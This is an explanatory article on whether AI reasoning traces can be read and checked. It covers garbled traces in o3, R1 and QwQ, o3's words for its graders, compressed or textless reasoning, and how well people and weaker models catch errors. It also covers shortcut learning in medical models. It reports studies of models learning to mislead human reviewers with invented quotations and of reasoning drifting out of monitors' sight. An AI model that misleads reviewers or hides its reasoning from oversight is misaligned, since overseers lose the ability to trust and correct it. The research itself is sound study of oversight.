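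Some of o3's unusual words did mean something. In a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked the model through a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. It rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on, but later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be grading or overseeing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only after a lot of manual reading, because each word looks normal on its own. In five test scenarios the model also wrote "Redwood", the name of a safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, testing or alignment.

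It is much harder to find a meaning for "disclaim disclaim". When one user added the odd words o3 often uses to a sudoku request, o3 ignored them and worked on the puzzle. When the user added random words instead, o3 commented on them and they affected its output. This suggests that o3 treats its own odd words as noise, at least when they appear in a prompt. Schoen objects that a word may work differently in a prompt than in a trace. The blogger nostalgebraist points to a trace in which o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row, which would be a very inefficient way to encode information.

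### Jose's fourteen models

OpenAI doesn't publish o3's raw traces, so Jose looked for similar text in models that outsiders can study. He gave 14 of them very hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond set, with the multiple-choice options removed. Ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read each trace in chunks of about 5,000 characters and scored each chunk for illegibility, on a scale starting at 1 for clear text.

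One question was how many products a certain chemical reaction can give. R1's trace started clearly, with a score of 1, but by the end it read "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which scored 8. The model's answer appeared in the middle of this passage.

Every reasoning model tested except Claude sometimes wrote garbled traces, but always followed them with a readable answer. The garbling got worse towards the end of a trace and was more common on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to make R1, almost never produced it, so Jose suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause.

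Jose then tested whether QwQ needed the garbled text. He cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave the model only the text before the cut and made it answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%. Splitting the traces into 500-character chunks gave similar results. Jose concluded that the garbled text was useful to the model.

But the cut also removes any good reasoning that comes later. Suppose a trace reads "Ten boxes hold 120 pencils. Marinade marinade. Five more hold 60." Cutting at the first "marinade" deletes the 60 as well, so the model may get the answer wrong even if "marinade" did nothing. A critic who made this objection to Jose proposed deleting only the nonsensical words, then retraining the model on the cleaned traces so that it could get used to them. The critic was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose expected a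 bigger fall for traces as garbled as o3's, partly because it is hard to tell which words matter. He had considered running a similar experiment but never did.

Retraining matters because a model can do worse just because its text looks unfamiliar. Caleb Biddulph asked another researcher to test this on a model that made biased decisions on loan applications. When the model had to answer without its usual reasoning, its performance fell from 99.5% to 81.3%. Biddulph thinks the reasoning had not helped the model answer, and that performance fell only because the model was not used to answering without it.

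Jose's other test avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the traces. He collected 100 answers from QwQ to each question and checked whether the more legible traces led to more correct answers. The correlation was positive on some questions and negative on others, and averaged 0.061, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With 100 answers per question, chance alone would often produce correlations of 0.1 in either direction, so the variation between questions is not very informative. The average counts against the idea that garbled text is a private language that works better than English, since garbled traces should have led to more correct answers if it were.

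Jose considered roughly the same three explanations. He thought a powerful private language unlikely because of the near-zero correlation. He also doubted that the text was a meaningless accident of training, because cutting it did harm. He preferred an explanation he called vestigial reasoning, in which the odd tokens contain no reasoning themselves but cue the model to take its next useful step. Biddulph, who coined the term, had used it more simply to mean text that is of no use to the finished model.

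### Making a model write nonsense

Leftovers of Biddulph's kind are easy to produce, because outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't separate harmless nonsense from useful working. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes training small models derived from R1 on school mathematics. The researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, and in some runs they also rewarded variety. The models began to write strange tokens while their accuracy held steady or rose.

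In one trace, a model worked out how long someone must babysit to afford a phone. It subtracted 240 from 800 and divided the remaining 560 by 80 to get 7 weeks. Between the steps were scraps of computer code and text in several foreign alphabets, which a reader could delete and still have a complete solution. Some of the same strange tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in separate training runs. If we saw only the finished traces, we might take this repetition as evidence of a shared code.

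The same researchers also tried to make a model compress its reasoning by rewarding correct answers close to a set length. With a budget of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful reasoning and adjusted the length of its text instead. One problem asked how far ahead the winner of a 200-metre race finishes if he takes 18 seconds and beats the other runner by 7 seconds. The model repeated that the answer was 14 metres. The correct answer is 56 metres, because the loser takes 25 seconds, runs at 8 metres per second and has covered 144 metres when the winner finishes.

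These were small models under unrealistic training conditions, and the high temperature garbled their final answers as well as their traces. The results don't explain o3, but they show that a model can write nonsense and still reason well in the readable text around it, and that pressure to be brief doesn't automatically produce an efficient code.

### The same model from another host

Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host open models. Each company sets up its own software, and a bad setup can damage what the model writes. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 normally wrote fluent traces, but some hosts intermittently returned "token soup", an almost random-looking mixture of words that looked just like Jose's R1 examples.

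*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three answers to each and GPT-4o as the grader. The important change was that Novita hosted the model instead of Targon.

| | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

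No trace from Novita scored above 5. Both hosts appear to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek no longer offers R1, so neither host can be compared with the maker's own setup. But Novita's version gave better answers, and a mistake in setting up a model is far more likely to make it worse than better.

Jose called the result "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper did not support some of its claims. He had relied on OpenRouter's labels when he should have tested which hosts were running the model properly. He thought his QwQ results probably depended less on the host, though he wasn't sure. He pointed out that garbled reasoning might help a model somewhat even if legible reasoning would help it more, and nostalgebraist agreed.

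So R1's worst garbling was most likely a fault. That doesn't fully explain why the final answers in Jose's data were always readable, when nostalgebraist had seen garbled text in answers as well as traces. An intermittent fault might miss the answers because they are much shorter than the traces and come after them, but no one has shown this.

### Graders that disagree

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (Bernick, 2026) describes another attempt to reproduce Jose's results. R1's traces were again readable, but Bernick also used Novita, so this didn't test R1 on a third host. QwQ's traces were about as illegible as in the original study, and possibly more so, so a bad host for R1 can't explain all of Jose's data.

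It is less clear that QwQ's high scores meant nonsense. When Bernick had GPT-4o grade Jose's R1 traces again, the scores barely changed, but when several models graded the same QwQ traces with the same instructions, they disagreed substantially. GPT-4o also tended to give worse scores to traces with a lot of Chinese, although a second model judged that nearly all of the Chinese made sense in context. Traces full of "wait" and "hmm" got worse scores too. The R1 trace rated most illegible in Bernick's own data, with a score of 5, was a long, tiring chemistry solution that repeatedly revised its description of a molecule's arrangement, but a chemist could follow it.

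In a gentler test than cutting traces short, Bernick gave the model one of its own complete traces, had it answer several times, and compared its accuracy with its usual accuracy on that question. For QwQ, more illegible traces led to more correct answers. This effect disappeared after Bernick controlled for trace length, so the illegible traces may have helped only because they were longer.

### How strongly does garbling signal a wrong answer?

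We can also use Jose's R1 data to estimate how much more likely an answer is to be wrong when its trace is garbled. Of about 300 answers, about 120 (40.3%) were incorrect and the other 180 were correct or partly correct. Of the 60 answers with highly garbled traces (a score of 7 or more), 42 were incorrect.

The usual measure of how strongly a sign points to a conclusion is the likelihood ratio. Here it compares how often garbling occurs with wrong answers and with the rest:

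P(garbled | wrong) / P(garbled | not wrong) = (42/120) / (18/180) = 0.35 / 0.10 = 3.5

Before anyone looks at the trace, the odds of an error are 120 to 180, or 2 to 3. Seeing a highly garbled trace multiplies those odds by 3.5, which makes them 7 to 3, or a 70% chance that the answer is wrong. For the other 240 traces, the chance is 78 in 240, or about 33%.

The result depends heavily on the model's overall error rate. If a model is wrong only 5% of the time, the odds of an error are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 3.5 to 19, or a probability of about 16%. Even if garbling were as strong a sign of error for that model as it was in Jose's data, rejecting every answer with a garbled trace would discard about five correct answers for every wrong one.

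It would also be a mistake to apply the 3.5 to other models, because much of it comes from the difficulty of the questions. On questions where Jose's three traces had an average score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong. Novita's traces for the same questions were readable, but 48% of its answers were still wrong, compared with 28.8% of its answers overall. Those percentages correspond to odds of 0.92 and 0.40, so Novita's odds of an error on the questions that drew garbled traces from Targon were 2.3 times its overall odds.

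The faulty setup accounts for another part. The questions are the same, so difficulty can't explain the rise from 48% to 78%. But the garbled text may not have caused the extra errors either, because the same fault could have spoiled both the traces and the answers. Where the fault was absent, R1 wrote no highly garbled traces, so the factor of 3.5 doesn't apply there.

Jose's correlation for QwQ is a useful comparison because it compares answers to the same question. Among those answers, legibility was almost uncorrelated with correctness. Garbling was therefore a fairly good sign that something had gone wrong for R1 on Targon, but a very weak one for QwQ.

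### Does training make language drift?

After the rerun, R1's garbled traces no longer counted as evidence for a private language, but o3's were still unexplained. In 2026, Schoen argued at length with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist about whether outcome-based reinforcement learning makes a model's language drift from ordinary English unless its developer prevents it.

Schoen thinks garbled reasoning text is a kind of private language. He expects it to resemble private notes, in which familiar words gradually take on meanings that only the writer knows, and doesn't claim that models invent a new language from nothing. His best evidence is the changing use of "watchers" in o3. He also cites R1-Zero's hard-to-read traces.

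1a3orn looked at DeepSeek V3.2, which seemed to be developing such a shorthand. Its training included a penalty for long traces. When it solved puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it dropped verbs and then some spaces, and it shortened the animals' names. But the shorthand didn't save any tokens. "Dog" is one token for this model, while "Dg" is two. A 92-token passage in shorthand came to 89 tokens when 1a3orn wrote the names out in full.

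The occasional Chinese in such traces supported the same conclusion. Some of it contained a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a common slip when people type Chinese by its pronunciation. A language model doesn't type, so it must have picked up the slip from human text. From this, 1a3orn concluded that these models are imitating the hasty notes that people write. This is good evidence about DeepSeek V3.2, but it doesn't apply to o3, whose repeated words look nothing like anyone's notes.

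nostalgebraist thinks o3 is the exception. Traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek models are much closer to ordinary English, and some of those models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If drift were the normal result, it should show up in more of them. Schoen replied that outsiders don't know what those companies did to keep their traces readable. This makes it hard to compare models. For example, Redwood Research described how some Anthropic models' traces were accidentally exposed to graders, so we can't infer from the clear English in Claude's traces what they would have looked like if no grader had seen them.

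But nostalgebraist pointed out that if hidden countermeasures can explain every readable trace, then no readable trace can count against Schoen's view. The one countermeasure that outsiders know something about is OpenAI's safety training, which worked directly on o3's traces and seems to have made them less readable. When Schoen examined versions of o3 from before that training, the extreme repetition of "disclaim disclaim illusions" was largely missing.

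At least two things are wrong with o3's traces. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" took on new meanings while the model was learning to solve problems, which is a real case of drift. The strings of "disclaim" came mostly from later training and look more like a leftover or a fault. Neither is good evidence of a private language that works better than English.

The evidence that drift is the *normal* result is weaker, because nearly all the clear cases come from one company, OpenAI. Apollo found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, up from 0.016% in GPT-5. But 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, in which case the drift would have carried over from o3. A company could settle the question by starting from a model with clean traces, rewarding only correct answers over a long training run, keeping the traces away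 from every grader, and publishing random samples from each stage.

### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning without text

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a review by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that read the model's raw reasoning traces. The institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and more often uses phrases whose meaning is unclear. It could still generally follow the reasoning, and expected that some of the obscure phrases would make sense to a reader with the right background. The institute studied only single exchanges, but it saw early signs that the traces become harder to read late in long tasks.

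Compressed text is different from token soup. For the 15 boxes of pencils, a compressed trace might read "10→120, 5→60, so 180". A reader can fill in the missing words, but this is harder when the text skips a step or uses a term without ever explaining it.

OpenAI found that Astra produces empty or almost empty traces more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also generally scored lower than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests of how much a trace reveals about what the model did, mainly because its traces were shorter and omitted the relevant evidence. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, though not in every test.

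A model can work without writing because most of its computation is not done in words. Each layer updates a list of thousands of numbers at every token's position. These numbers can represent an intermediate result, such as 120, that the model never writes, as the experiments with rows of dots showed. Writing a token discards most of this detail. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, since 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. A list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, although a model may use only a small part of that capacity.

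The UK institute measured how far Astra can get without written reasoning by making it answer competition mathematics problems immediately. It estimated that Astra can solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used a wider range of tasks and estimated that the figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier forecast that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

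The same tests showed large gains on tasks in which each step depends on the one before. That is surprising, because a single pass through a fixed stack of layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. A looped transformer can raise that limit by sending its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Using forty layers four times gives the model 160 layers' worth of sequential steps, with no extra text. Raschka discusses this design in an article about Astra, but treats the claims about the model's architecture as rumours. An ordinary transformer could also have improved by learning to do more in each layer, and its written traces would not show which explanation was right.

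## How well do people judge reasoning that they can read?

Most reasoning traces are in readable English, and people tend to judge them as they would a colleague's notes. If each sentence seems to follow from the last, they trust the result. Researchers have tested whether readers can use this impression to work out how the model got its answer and to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Which sentence made the difference?

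Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences of a trace the model depended on. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 easy word problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later "target" sentence again. The target sentence s_t depends on an earlier sentence s_c if

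M(q, s₁ … s_t₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_t₋₁ without s_c)

where M is the next sentence the model writes, given the question q and the sentences listed, and ≉ means that the two results differ in meaning. The model always chose its most probable token, so random variation could not explain a change. Another language model compared the old and new sentences, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 multiple-choice questions about machine reasoning. Each question asked which of four sentences, when deleted, changed a later sentence, and showed how the changed sentence began. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and no one reached 50%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time made no significant difference. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions (the paper's abstract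 gives 42%).

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly total, which is 540 metres. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a sentence repeating that he runs 3 sprints 3 times a week and that each is 60 m
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
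- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C. Without it, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" and doesn't restate the length of a sprint until later. B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only one that contains the number 60.

But B is a reasonable answer. The 60 also appears in the problem, so the model can still copy it from there when B is deleted, and the test then misses the model's dependence on B. Deleting C changed the next sentence, but there is no reason to think it changed the 540. Levy and colleagues didn't measure effects on the final answer.

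Some of the dependencies may also be very slight. In another problem, the model worked out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see," but most readers thought it depended on the sentence that calculated the discount. When two continuations are almost equally probable, deleting nearly anything could switch the model from one to the other.

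Readers could spot some simple arithmetic links. For example, most saw that "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16." Readers scored 37.8% on R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score was below chance, which suggests that readers were misled by sentences that looked relevant.

So a reader may follow every sentence and still not know what made the model stop and check its work. This matters much more for judging the system than for judging the answer.

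### Traces that train models well and tire people out

A trace that is useful for training a model can also be unpleasant for a person to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time. They trained them on R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and correct traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts. R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. The program's traces were among the least effective.

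The researchers then showed each type of trace to 25 people, who rated five examples for how easy they were to predict, follow and understand. (The paper gives the total number of participants as 100 in some places and 125 in others.) R1's traces averaged about 3.4 out of 5, the lowest of the four types, and the program's averaged about 4.8. R1's traces scored 4.65 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, compared with 2.31 and 2.42 for the program's.

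Someone who rejected the traces that were tiring to read would have discarded the ones that usually trained models best. But the participants didn't have to decide whether any answer was right, so the ratings measure how comfortable the traces were to read, not how well people could check them. The types of trace also differed in length and style, so we can't tell which feature people disliked.

### Wrong answers that read well

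The opposite mistake is to accept a wrong answer because the reasoning is fluent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes this more likely. RLHF rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound good, the model can earn rewards by sounding good.

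Reviewers had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program it wrote. Training the models with rewards hardly changed how often they were right, but it made their mistakes more convincing. For questions about stories, reviewers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it with one reward, and 46.7% before and 70.2% after with another. For programs, they accepted 29.6% of wrong answers before training and 47.9% after.

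The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. They also wrote tangled programs that reviewers could check only by running a few simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the tests the reviewer wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with this training. According to their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR), the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned rewards was not given the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When the critics fixed these problems for one of the two story rewards and switched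 to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team replied that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that the team had withheld the story to imitate reviewers with no time to read it. This is a weak defence, because the paper presented its set-up as standard practice. But the critics didn't repeat the human part of the study. The original experiment still shows that reviewers accept more errors when a model has learned to sound convincing, though it is poor evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

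Later studies avoid this dispute by controlling what readers see. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each. Each explanation gave a moral verdict on a situation described in words and a picture. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had planted an error in the others. Readers reported an error in:

- 15.5% of the sound explanations
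- 39.4% of those with a missing step
- 66.3% of those with an invented detail
- 69.0% of those that contradicted themselves

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and Park and colleagues found they were also the most common fault in explanations that models wrote without tampering. The 39.4% figure probably overstates how well readers detected errors, because some of those readers would have reported an error anyway. Wording such as "definitely" and "without doubt" cut the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 40%, although readers didn't report trusting the system more.

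Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. When bad mathematics usually came with bad writing, a referee could reasonably use the writing to decide which papers deserved less time. Good prose is much weaker evidence of good mathematics when AI writes the proof.

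### Does expertise help?

Experts do better in some respects, but written reasoning can mislead them too. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with suggestions from an AI. When the AI was wrong and gave only its verdict, tutors made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time and the public 75.5%. When it also gave written reasoning, tutors were wrong 75.0% of the time and the public 79.7%, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

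People often agree with an AI even when they have information that it lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was missing a crucial piece of information. They still agreed with it 77.3% of the time without seeing its reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version of the reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

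Experts in research mathematics can disagree about what is wrong with a proof even when they agree about its result. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of AI-written proofs, had several experts grade the same 43 questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. The graders who normally mark each question know its subject better, so they might be more consistent. Still, one expert's verdict on a proof's logic is weaker evidence than their verdict on its result.

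Short, simple traces are much easier to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested 50 people on GPT-5 traces of about four steps. When the traces were plain step-by-step text, readers found the exact location of a planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of correct traces. With the most popular format, which set out a plan before carrying it out, readers found 57.1% of the errors and reported an error in 19.2% of correct traces.

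Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the figures for each format rest on at most 50 judgments. Still, most readers found the mistake when the reasoning had four plain steps and one clear error, which is evidence that people are not simply bad at checking reasoning. Their preferences, however, were a poor guide to which formats helped them.

### Can a weaker model do the reading?

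Nobody can read every trace from a busy system, so developers also use language models as readers. A small, cheap model may be easier to trust than the system it checks, but it has to be able to follow the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,000 traces from 12 open models. They gave a small model the first part of a stronger model's trace and had it finish the problem. Their main score is

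average of μ(x) over all cut-off points x

where μ(x) is the small model's accuracy after it has seen the first x% of the trace. A high score means that the small model could use the stronger model's steps, often well before the end.

GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, came 11th for how much its traces helped the small models. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. This is weak, and using only the models' overall rankings weakens it to about −0.17. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for helpfulness. A strong model's traces evidently need not be hard for a weaker model to use.

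R1 ranked high even though people found its traces very tiring. Longer traces generally helped the small models more, with a correlation of 0.68, perhaps because the extra length gives a small model more steps to build on. Tests with small models therefore don't show whether a human reviewer would cope with a trace, and shortening a trace that people find long-winded may not help a machine reader.

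The researchers also had weak models judge whether whole traces were right or wrong. They scored the judges with F1, which is high only if a judge catches most wrong traces and rarely flags right ones. On mathematics problems that most of the 12 models had got wrong, the judges scored 0.804 on Kimi's traces but only 0.470 on GPT-OSS-120B's. When the researchers planted the errors themselves, the scores were 0.934 and 0.832, so tests with planted errors can make a judge look better than it is. On graduate science questions, traces that were easier to continue were no easier to judge after adjusting for length. The judges probably didn't know enough science to notice a false statement.

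### False rejection and false acceptance

A reviewer's false rejection rate is the share of right answers they reject, and their false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers they accept. We need to know both, because a reviewer could get either rate to zero by accepting or rejecting every answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both. They gave school leavers problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group had 25 people.

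| What readers saw besides the answer | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.6% | 54.2% |
| The full trace | 25.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 32.3% | 46.9% |

In the table, the full trace cut false rejections by almost 15 percentage points and did not change false acceptances. This is more favorable to traces than Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right. The rate of false acceptance was lowest when people saw arguments for and against. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

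The same study gives a direct test of readers' sense that a trace makes sense. After each problem, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that they found the trace helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. As evidence that an answer is right, this feeling has a likelihood ratio of

P(helpful | right) / P(helpful | wrong) = 0.62 / 0.51 ≈ 1.2

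which would raise even odds only to 6 to 5, or a 55% chance that the answer is right. Yet when people found the trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. Some of them may have decided that the answer was right first and called the trace helpful for that reason. Either way, the feeling had much more to do with acceptance than with correctness.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, rather than half the time as in this experiment, and its reviewers make errors at the rates in the table for the full trace. Out of 1,000 answers, they would reject about 238 of the 950 right ones and accept 27 of the 50 wrong ones. Their review would reduce the share of wrong answers only from 5% of all answers to about 3.7% of those accepted.

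We can also work out when such a review is better than accepting everything. Let C_A be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and C_R the cost of rejecting a right one. If we ignore the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile when

0.05 × 0.46 × C_A > 0.95 × 0.25 × C_R

because it catches 46% of the wrong answers and loses 25% of the right ones. This is true only if accepting a wrong answer costs more than about ten times as much as rejecting a right one. For a reviewer who could judge whole answers as well as Lim's readers judged four plain steps, catching 95.5% of errors and raising false alarms on 7.7% of correct work, the threshold would be only about one and a half times.

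## When can a step that rests only on a correlation be relied on?

A reader can understand a step and still not know whether to rely on it. For example, a program learned a rule from hospital records much like "This patient has asthma, so she is less likely to die of pneumonia." Such a step rests only on a correlation between a cue and the right answer in the training data. Some of these cues are shortcuts that fail when circumstances change, but others keep working even though no one can explain why.

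### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program, which learned readable rules, associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

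The rule correctly predicted outcomes for patients who got the usual care. It was dangerous because the project's aim was to use its predictions to decide who got that care. A hospital that followed the rule and sent asthma patients home would have denied them the treatment that was keeping such patients alive.

The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, which no one could interpret. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the network, for example by retraining it without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also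 got especially prompt treatment, the network might have learned that they were safe to send home.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature, such as age or temperature, and for a few pairs of features, so a doctor can look at each score as a graph. The model found the asthma pattern again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the original project had missed. Its AUC was slightly higher than that of logistic regression, so in this case readability did not reduce accuracy. A doctor can delete or redraw a graph that looks wrong, but could easily miss a misleading pattern that agreed with medical expectations.

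### Photo tags and hospital markers

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that sorted photographs into categories such as "horse" and "car". The program scored very well on a standard collection of 9,963 images. The researchers then used a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to the program's answer. In some horse pictures, it highlighted the bottom left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

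When the researchers cut out the tag, the program became much less confident that it was looking at a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference. But that network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added around the edges of the pictures. The tags went unnoticed for almost a decade. Ordinary testing couldn't expose the program's reliance on them, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags.

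This kind of success is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts had apparently verified the performance. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been responding to the questioner's posture.

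Medical images contain similar cues. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because of this difference, ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

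A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined. But it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, since recognising the hospital doesn't help when every patient is from the same one. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Recognising the hospital had inflated the 0.931, so the lower score in Indiana doesn't mean the network got worse at reading lungs.

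Zech and colleagues also varied how much the pneumonia rate in the training data differed between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641 respectively. This suggests that an easy shortcut can keep a network from learning the real signs of disease, although the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

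The early systems for detecting COVID-19 had an even bigger problem, because nearly all their positive X-rays came from one source and their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers then swapped the small left/right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. This divided the network's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the infected patient and multiplied them by about a million for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect.

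### A cue that is right 95% of the time

An invented example shows how a cue can be very accurate in one hospital and useless in another. Hospital A uses a portable scanner, which prints a mark on each X-ray, for patients too ill to leave their beds. Hospital B uses the same kind of scanner for everyone in one building, whatever their illness. Each hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them from patients with pneumonia. A model outputs "pneumonia" whenever it finds the mark.

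| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marked | 180 | 100 |
| Pneumonia, unmarked | 20 | 100 |
| No pneumonia, marked | 30 | 400 |
| No pneumonia, unmarked | 770 | 400 |
| Correct answers | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of pneumonia if marked | 86% | 20% |

At Hospital A, the mark has a likelihood ratio of (180/200) / (30/800) = 24, which makes it strong evidence of pneumonia. At Hospital B, the ratio is (100/200) / (400/800) = 1, so the mark is not evidence either way, and a marked X-ray has the same 20% chance of showing pneumonia as any other.

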